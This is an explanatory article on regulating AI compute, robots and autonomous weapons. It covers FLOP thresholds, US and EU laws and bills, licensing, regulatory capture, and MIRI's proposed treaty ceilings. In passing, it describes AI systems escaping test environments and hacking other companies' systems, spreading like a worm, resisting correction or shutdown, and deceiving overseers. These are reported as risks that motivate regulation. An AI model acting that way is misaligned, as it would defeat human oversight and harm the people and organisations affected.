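# Proposals to limit computing power, robots and drones to prevent civilisational harm

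## What would be regulated, and the harms at issue

Various proposals would have governments restrict the hardware behind artificial intelligence (AI) and automation to prevent damage that a civilisation could not recover from. They cover robots, weapons that choose their own targets (many of them drones), and the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Some would only require companies to report very large training runs. Others would cap every country's computing by treaty, issue tradable permits for robots, or ban some autonomous weapons outright.

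No single law covers computing power, robots and drones, and different groups want limits on each for different reasons. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI focus mostly on computing power. The Red Cross, campaigners and a majority of states are pressing for limits on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, countries agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, as The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). People who want to limit robots fear mass unemployment, or an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots and factories until production grows too fast for anyone to govern.

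### Computing power

Compute is shorthand for the computing power that trains or runs an AI system. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is a total, in FLOP, while chip speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make the rate the car's speed.

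Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. For weeks or months, the developer's computers train a model by repeatedly feeding it data, measuring how wrong its predictions are and adjusting the parameters. Running the finished model, called inference, means using those parameters to compute an answer to a user's question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service answers hundreds of millions of people, so the total compute used for inference can eventually exceed that used for training by several orders of magnitude.

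Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. It had also found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If 2025 was similar, final training runs used less than a quarter of the company's compute. A rule that covers only those runs would miss the rest, whereas a limit on how many chips a company may have would cover all of it.

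Large-scale AI work runs on specialised chips, developed from the graphics processors in gaming computers, that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Their capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the format common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Without sparsity the peak is half as high, and *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses 989.4 trillion, or about 10^15 FLOP per second.

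From there the compute of a training run is a multiplication:

compute = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak performance that chips deliver in practice. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s.

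A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. It would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about 290 days to reach 10^26. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have chosen these two amounts as thresholds.

By current standards, 10,000 chips is a small cluster. The largest AI data centre has doubled in size every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The table below repeats the calculation for sites of those sizes. The last column is the size of xAI's Grok 4 training run, the largest in a mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI.

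| H100-equivalents, at 40% utilisation | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 145 days |
| 760,000 | 9 hours | 4 days | 19 days |

The bottom row slightly overstates what the hardware can do, because it assumes that a company gives the whole site to one run and keeps utilisation up at that scale. Still, the largest sites can now do in less than a week what would take a 10,000-chip cluster most of a year. In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP came out in February 2025, and the trend pointed to around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

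Developers can also count the arithmetic without knowing anything about the chips. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of training data, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each token, the computer performs two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the model. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches 10^25 FLOP after one pass through about 17 trillion tokens. This method is useful to a regulator because the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens before the run begins.

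There is less agreement on what to include in the total. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model learns from general data. The EU's AI Act also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

### Why compute attracts regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument for regulating AI through its hardware. It rates computing power as easier to govern than the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

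Compute is detectable because a big training run needs thousands of chips in a large building with a large power supply. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, large for its time, drew more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while no comparable measure exists for talent. Finally, very few suppliers make it. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only ASML produces. Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, compared compute with uranium in the University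 of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* announcement of the work, because nuclear controls also concentrate on a vital input that is slow, difficult and expensive to process.

Sastry and colleagues also argued for acting at the training stage because a regulator who waits until people are using a model may never find all the copies. A finished model runs on comparatively few chips, and someone can steal it or the developer can publish it.

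The paper prescribed no policies, and its authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, differed widely over which would be desirable. Its point about detection has, if anything, grown stronger for the biggest developers, since OpenAI's computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The paper also acknowledged that governments would need other tools for systems that are small but still dangerous, such as specialised military AI. The software that steers a small armed drone needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, which is one reason why people who worry about such weapons want separate rules for them.

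### Robots, drones and autonomous weapons

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or handles things under a computer's control. The term covers factory welding arms, warehouse carts, vacuum cleaners and humanoids. Proposals for limits mainly concern general-purpose robots, since a machine that can do most manual jobs can also help build more machines. Any permit scheme would have to define which robots are general-purpose, because a count that treated a humanoid and a vacuum cleaner as equal would be close to useless.

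A drone is a vehicle with no crew on board, usually an aircraft, though armies also use the word for boats and ground vehicles. Like chips, robots and drones are physical and countable, but they mostly lack the concentrated supply chain that makes chips easier to regulate. Many companies make them, often from ordinary motors, batteries and cameras.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signal that matches a general profile of a target. Nobody picks the particular target, and the person who activated the weapon cannot know beforehand exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

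A remotely piloted drone, however deadly, falls outside this definition because a human operator selects the target and fires the weapon. According to an older question-and-answer paper from the ICRC, this remains true if the drone has an autopilot, automatic navigation, or a function that keeps the weapon locked on to a target the operator has already chosen.

Many autonomous weapons are not drones and contain no AI. Landmines meet the definition, as do some of the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles. The Israeli Harpy is both a drone and an autonomous weapon. Its operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is, and it circles until it detects radar emissions that match a stored library, then dives on the source, as Aurel Sari describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). For many newer drones, software alone may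 determine whether they are autonomous weapons, so the same airframe could qualify on one mission and not on the next.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is in dispute. The *Rolling Text* (2025), drafted by an expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress uses "or" instead of "and", which would cover many more systems because each would need only one of the three abilities.

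### Kinds of rule

Six kinds of rule come up in the proposals:

- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, such as reporting or safety tests. It does not forbid the training.
- A licence is government permission that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model.
- A compute ceiling is an amount of training compute that nobody may exceed.
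- A quota limits how much compute or how many robots a country or company may add or use for a given purpose, and in some versions holders can trade their shares as permits.
- A ban forbids a kind of object altogether, as the treaty against anti-personnel landmines does.
- A rule on use leaves the object legal and restricts where, when or against what people may use it.

Thresholds and ceilings are easy to confuse because both are set in FLOP. Suppose the number is 10^26 and a company plans a training run that would exceed it, using the 10,000 chips in the example above. A threshold would require the company to send the government a report, and perhaps test results, while a ceiling would require it to stop training at about day 290. A licence requirement at the same number would prevent it from starting until an official approved.

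The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of others. The ban would cover weapons that target people and those whose behaviour the user cannot predict or explain. Other autonomous weapons could be used only where no civilians are present, with limits on the type of target, the area and the duration of use.

### Five harms

Civilisational harm means damage that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes people's control over their future. The people who propose limits are concerned about five dangers, some of which can take forms that fall short of civilisational harm.

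Loss of control of AI means that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Sastry and colleagues mention that a model could spread itself through networks like a computer worm. The worst scenarios usually involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

In mass-casualty misuse, an AI follows the instructions of a user who wants to kill a great many people. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, cited the risk of models that would make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and of models that enable powerful cyberattacks.

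The category of war and automated killing covers conflicts that machines start or escalate faster than leaders can react, and the use of cheap autonomous weapons to kill very large numbers of people. The ICRC warns of escalation, but it argues mainly for protecting civilians and soldiers under the existing laws of war, an argument that does not depend on autonomous weapons threatening a civilisation.

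Concentration of power means that a small group, whether a company, a government or a few individuals, uses AI, robots or armed drones to rule without anyone else's cooperation. Rulers have so far needed soldiers, police and workers, all of whom could refuse. Limits could also add to this danger, because they give the state power over who may have chips or robots. Sastry and colleagues list centralisation among the risks of governing compute.

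Mass unemployment is the hardest harm to classify as civilisational or not. If machines do most jobs more cheaply than people can, most people will lose their wages. That would be a disaster for them, but a government could in principle soften it by taxing the machines' owners and sharing out the money. The harm becomes civilisational only if people who are no longer needed as workers also permanently lose their political say.

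Everyday accidents are a separate matter, such as when a warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm, a hobby drone falls on a car, or a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. These accidents may be common and may together kill many people, but after each one, courts, insurers and regulators can still compensate the victim and make the manufacturer fix the product. Limits set in advance impose burdens even when nothing would have gone wrong, and Sastry and colleagues advise using controls on compute only where the risk justifies acting beforehand. The same test applies to weapons. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian van for a rocket launcher, people die and someone may have broken the law of war, but threatening a civilisation would take a great many such weapons, or a war that nobody can stop.

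## The case for compute thresholds that trigger oversight or a licence

A regulator who wants to act before anything goes wrong must identify early the few training runs that might matter among a very large number. Most lawmakers who have tried to do this have used compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of that choice and treats the threshold as an initial filter. Models above the threshold get further scrutiny, and the results determine what their developers must do.

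### Why compute works as a first filter

The argument starts from scaling laws, the measured pattern that training a model with more compute lowers its loss, which is the size of its errors when it predicts data. Lower loss tends to go with more capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. It will probably also have more users who rely on it more heavily, so its failures will do more harm. Each of these links is approximate, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

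Regulators can apply a compute threshold before a model is trained, because the developer knows in advance how much compute the training will use. Capability tests and user numbers are better indicators of a model's dangers, but regulators cannot test a model before it exists or count its users before release. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also confirm the compute figure without seeing the code or the data. Developers gain fairly little by using less compute to stay under the threshold, since they will generally end up with a weaker model.

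Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to let regulators see what companies are building and to make those companies spend enough on understanding the risks. They would choose a model's safeguards based on tests of its capabilities rather than on the threshold, because any threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They would let a precaution apply automatically above the threshold, provided the developer can have it lifted once tests show it is unnecessary. They think most rules on AI should not depend on compute.

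The exact threshold matters less if crossing it only triggers an inquiry. When Heim and Koessler wrote, training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest models take about 20 months to go from the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the American one of 10^26, so the choice between them is largely about how soon oversight begins. Exactly which stages of training are counted also matters less. Heim and Koessler would leave out fine-tuning, which usually added about 1% to the compute used in pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was about 14%, equivalent to about five weeks of growth. This advice has held up less well than the rest, because developers now use far more compute in the later stages of training, and legislators have mostly chosen to count those stages.

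Nobody knows where the threshold should be, or even whether it should rise or fall. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time and may eventually make any fixed threshold ineffective. But a regulator should raise it if models just above it turn out to be safe, or if falling prices push many small developers over it.

### From an executive order to state law

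The 10^26 threshold entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. A company that was training a model above that threshold, or planned to, had to notify the federal government and describe how it protected the model's weights, the file of parameters that a thief could copy and run. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The owner of a computing cluster had to report it if its theoretical peak reached 10^20 FLOP per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, the size of the largest AI data centre a year after the order. President Trump revoked the order, which had never prohibited training a model, in January 2025.

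The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines that hold it. A provider may contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a guide to the definitions by the think tank Third Way. The Act is closer to Heim and Koessler's filter than any other law in force, because evidence about a particular model can move it into or out of the category.

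California first tried a stronger measure, SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol and keep the ability to shut down every copy under their control, and the bill placed duties on cloud companies and auditors too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing among other things that a small specialised model might be as dangerous as an expensive one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, finds no shutdown requirement in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

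Newsom then commissioned an expert group, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favoured transparency and testing by outsiders. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped most of the rest. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act originally set a $100 million minimum for computing costs and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from the output of larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation's comparison of the definitions.

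| Measure | Which models or developers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 | Notify the government, report on security, share test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, plus models the Commission designates | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
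| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26; strictest duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | California's definitions since March 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
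| Illinois SB 315 | Follows the California model | Similar, plus compulsory third-party evaluation | Enacted 2026 |

Some people who dislike most regulation support the state laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that a government may lock in bad rules if it acts early and may leave people exposed if it waits. They defend SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because compulsory disclosure gives the government evidence in the meantime.

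SB 53 mostly provides evidence. If a company reports that its model is dangerous and releases it anyway, California may be able to fine the company for breaking its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't let the state halt the model. The state's advisers now think this is too little. On 18 November 2026, California published another report commissioned by Newsom, which recommends emergency shutdown orders and a power to "cap" recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on this with the legislature from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

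### Licensing

A licence goes further than a threshold because the developer has to wait for approval. The risk of irreversible harm is a better argument for licensing AI than the comparison with medicines and aircraft that supporters usually make. A fine cannot recover model weights once someone has stolen or published them, and a penalty does little to deter a company that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe.

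In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published an early and detailed design in a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill sorted systems into four tiers (low, medium, high and extremely high concern), using training compute as an initial guide. Low-concern systems, which included nearly everything on the market, would have needed no permission. Developers of medium-concern systems would have had to register their plans and keep testing during training, in case the model proved more capable than expected. Systems in the upper two tiers would have needed a permit from a new federal agency. A short form would have let narrow tools, such as weather forecasting, through quickly. Congress never took up the bill, but most of its parts have reappeared in the 2026 bills.

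A licence to release a model does not cover one that its developer is still testing or already using in-house. Such a model can break out of its test environment, a spy can copy it, or the company can use it to develop its successor. A licence to train covers these risks, but officials then have to judge a model that does not yet exist, using little more than the compute figure and the developer's plans. For its medium tier, the Center for AI Policy proposes registration followed by repeated tests during training. This seems the most sensible compromise, though it creates more work for everybody.

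In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty". Countries would agree on a compute threshold above which development needs rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and governance, and an international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise the auditors. The institutes could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable. This condition distinguishes the plan from treaties that would cap compute whatever the audits found. The scheme therefore depends on auditors recognising an unacceptable risk in time, and on governments accepting a verdict against their own companies.

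The United States has moved towards a form of licensing without passing a law. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered government review of models before release, then in June settled for voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. According to CSIS, the White House also used export controls on 12 June to bar anyone who was not a U.S. citizen from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received clearance for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress argues that this amounts to government approval for frontier models.

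In these interventions, officials reacted to what a model could do rather than to a FLOP count. Capability is closer to the danger, but officials had no published standard for when a model was safe enough. A group of senators complained about this in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, and called for a statute so that companies and their customers would know the rules. Someone who dislikes licensing may still prefer a licence with criteria and a right of appeal over instructions by phone from the White House.

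### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support it, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The draft included reporting duties and compulsory third-party audits for frontier developers, according to *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that government testing would have been voluntary and that the draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

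The frontier parts of the draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced on 23 July. This version is the clearest American example of compute as a filter. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later substantial modifications, and then sorts developers by money:

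- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual independent audit.
- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence, which can inspect its unredacted records at any time.

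The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

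"Catastrophic" here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This threshold is far below civilisational harm, which is sensible because a regulator who had to prove a threat to civilisation would probably never issue an order. The word "imminent" is more of a problem, because a model could get better at deceiving its overseers so slowly that the danger is never obvious to the Secretary at any particular time. The implementing office also looks ill-equipped for its duties, which range from licensing the verifiers to reviewing every incident report, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues.

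Trahan outlined a revised version of the July bill on 19 November. The original would have stopped states from imposing similar new duties, a clause its sponsors aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The revision makes the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

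Two stronger bills followed within weeks. On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who is a Republican. One reason Jacobs gave for it, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), is that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before external use and also before internal use, which a release licence does not cover.

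The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), with the July bill added. None of these bills is law.

| Bill | What a model has to satisfy | Who examines it | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Above 10^26, a verifier's judgement that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk (very large developers only) | Licensed private verifiers | Temporary emergency orders |
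| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verifiers | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company | Government can block release and issue emergency halts |

The July bill uses compute to determine who the law covers. Under MONITOR and SAFE, what happens to a particular model depends on an examination of the model itself, much as Heim and Koessler wanted. The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. No threshold law has done this before. Compute is one of those inputs, so the Center could use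 this power to impose something close to a compute ceiling.

Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the bills but think its biggest problem is its timetable. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Some people who worry about recursive self-improvement think it could arrive by the summer of 2027.

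### The burden on small developers

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to SB 1047 from the start. Its *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) argued that the bill would needlessly hamper American innovation and that part of its definition was unintelligible. The early text also covered models of "similar general capability" to those above the compute threshold, but did not specify how to measure this. The complaint about vagueness was fair, but it supports using a plain number, because a start-up can tell whether it has used 10^26 operations.

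A harder version of the objection is that a fixed threshold that covers only the largest companies today will cover ordinary companies later, because compute keeps getting cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security that the price of a training run of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The 2024 figure is plausible, since such a run takes about 69 million hours of H100 time at 40% utilisation, which implies a price of roughly $2.20 an hour. The article adds that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, a leading model of early 2025, with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars.

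One remedy legislators have tried is to add a second test in dollars, like the $100 million floor in SB 1047. As computing prices fall, a dollar floor automatically raises the effective threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $31 million, for example, $100 million buys about 3.2 × 10^26. The threshold rises even if the models just below it have become dangerous, which may be a reason not to want a dollar floor.

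The other remedy, which has largely won out in the United States, considers company size. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a developer does not reach the "large" tier until it has spent $1 billion, enough for six runs of 10^26 operations at the 2024 price or 32 at the price projected for 2029. Until then, it must report on each new model and give notice of serious incidents. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, described the bill as aimed at a "handful of companies". The bill also allows the regulator to raise the thresholds. The summary mentions no power to lower them, although Heim and Koessler thought that efficiency gains might make lowering them necessary.

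A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment goes further and proposes regulating the large companies themselves, on the grounds that any definition based on a model's features will quickly go out of date. Financial regulators already treat banks and insurers this way. But this approach can miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, which a regulator worried about loss of control would presumably want to examine first. FRONTIER's tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that had raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on training and earned nothing would sit in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. SB 53's revenue test has the same gap.

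These tiers keep the burden on small American developers light, so the objection is weak against the laws now in force. It is stronger against a low threshold with no test of company size, like the EU's. If a 10^25 run costs a tenth as much as a 10^26 run, crossing the EU's threshold would have cost about $15 million in 2024 and would cost about $3 million by 2029, which many start-ups could pay.

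### Regulatory capture

Capture means that the companies a law is meant to restrain shape it for their own benefit. They might make the rules heavy enough to keep out smaller rivals. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, when it was the market leader. Or they might make the rules so light that they change nothing, while giving the public the impression that the industry is being overseen.

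Critics called Anthropic's draft federal bill both too broad and too weak. *Politico* published the draft, which the company had been circulating among lawmakers, in October 2026. The investor David Sacks objected that it treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company said it would revise the draft.

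The state laws fit the worry that rules will be too weak better than the worry that they will shut out rivals. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluators, and California's legislators added the same duty to SB 53 in July 2025. Both states dropped the requirement from the final text, New York after fierce opposition. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* observes that much of SB 53 writes into law what the major companies already claim to do. A defender would reply that this still has value, because it makes companies legally accountable for promises they could otherwise quietly drop. Companies also do not always get their way, since Illinois kept the requirement for outside evaluators.

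Auditors can also be captured by the industry they audit. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the developer chooses and hires the verifier. A similar arrangement served investors badly when banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage bonds. To guard against this, the bill would require verifiers to hold a government licence and Congress's audit office to report every year on whether they remain independent of the industry. The SAFE draft avoids the problem by using government staff, who would have to know enough to judge the models and be willing to turn down the salaries offered by the companies they inspect.

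The more discretion a rule gives officials, the more room there is for regulatory capture. A FLOP count leaves little to dispute, but a licence depends on an official's judgement that a model is safe enough, and that official may favour a friendly company or punish one that has displeased the president. The FRONTIER Act's hearings, time limits and court appeals are meant to limit this drawback of licensing, but they would also slow the government down when it was right.

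## The case for ceilings and quotas on computing power

Supporters of ceilings and quotas think developers should not build some kinds of AI until somebody knows how to make them safe. A licensing office would decide which models to allow one at a time, while a compute ceiling bans every model above a certain size in advance. Officials then don't have to judge whether each large model is safe, which they may be unable to do, but the ceiling also bans large models that would have been harmless.

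In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. But the letter sets no numerical limit, and no government could enforce the ban as written, because nobody can tell in advance whether a training run will produce a superintelligence.

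### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, has put numbers on the idea. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, and let people go on using the AI they already have. The draft has four main limits:

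- A developer who plans a training run above 10^22 FLOP must declare it, get approval in advance and let inspectors monitor it. The inspectors can pause the run.
- Nobody may post-train a model with more than 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is the training a developer does after the long first stage, and here it includes any further training of models older than the agreement.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
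- Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must keep it in a registered facility that inspectors can enter.

The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold at which duties begin in Europe and a hundredth of the American threshold. Developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. Training a model at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

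Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly equivalent to a well-funded university lab's cluster. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place or connected by a network faster than 25 gigabits per second. Two servers with eight H100s each would be at the limit. A third in the same building would bring all three under the rule, and the country would have 120 days from the treaty's start to move them into a declared facility.

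The cluster limit follows from the training limits. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so they take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, to reach 10^22 FLOP. The table repeats this calculation for the other limits and for a large data centre.

| Training compute | Significance | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring begins | 2 weeks | 3 minutes |
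| 10^23 FLOP | Ceiling for post-training | 5 months | 33 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling for all training | 4 years | 6 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Size of the Grok 4 run | 2,000 years | 4 months |

MIRI says 16 chips would take 730 days to reach the ceiling, half the time shown in the table. Its figure is consistent with chips running at their full theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s do twice as fast as 16-bit.

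Someone with 16 unregistered chips could pass the monitoring threshold in a fortnight, but would need years to reach the ceiling and could never train anything like Grok 4. A registered data centre with 100,000 chips could exceed the ceiling in an afternoon. Inspectors would have to know what its chips were doing, since counting them would achieve very little.

### Why MIRI's numbers are so low

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why MIRI put its ceiling well below the compute used for the models of 2025, even though MIRI doesn't think those models were dangerous in the sense it cares about. MIRI limits compute for the reason Heim and Koessler gave, that nobody can test a model before it exists, but nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Scaling laws can't be used to work out the amount, because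 a lower loss is hard to translate into particular abilities and the laws hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right response is to brake.

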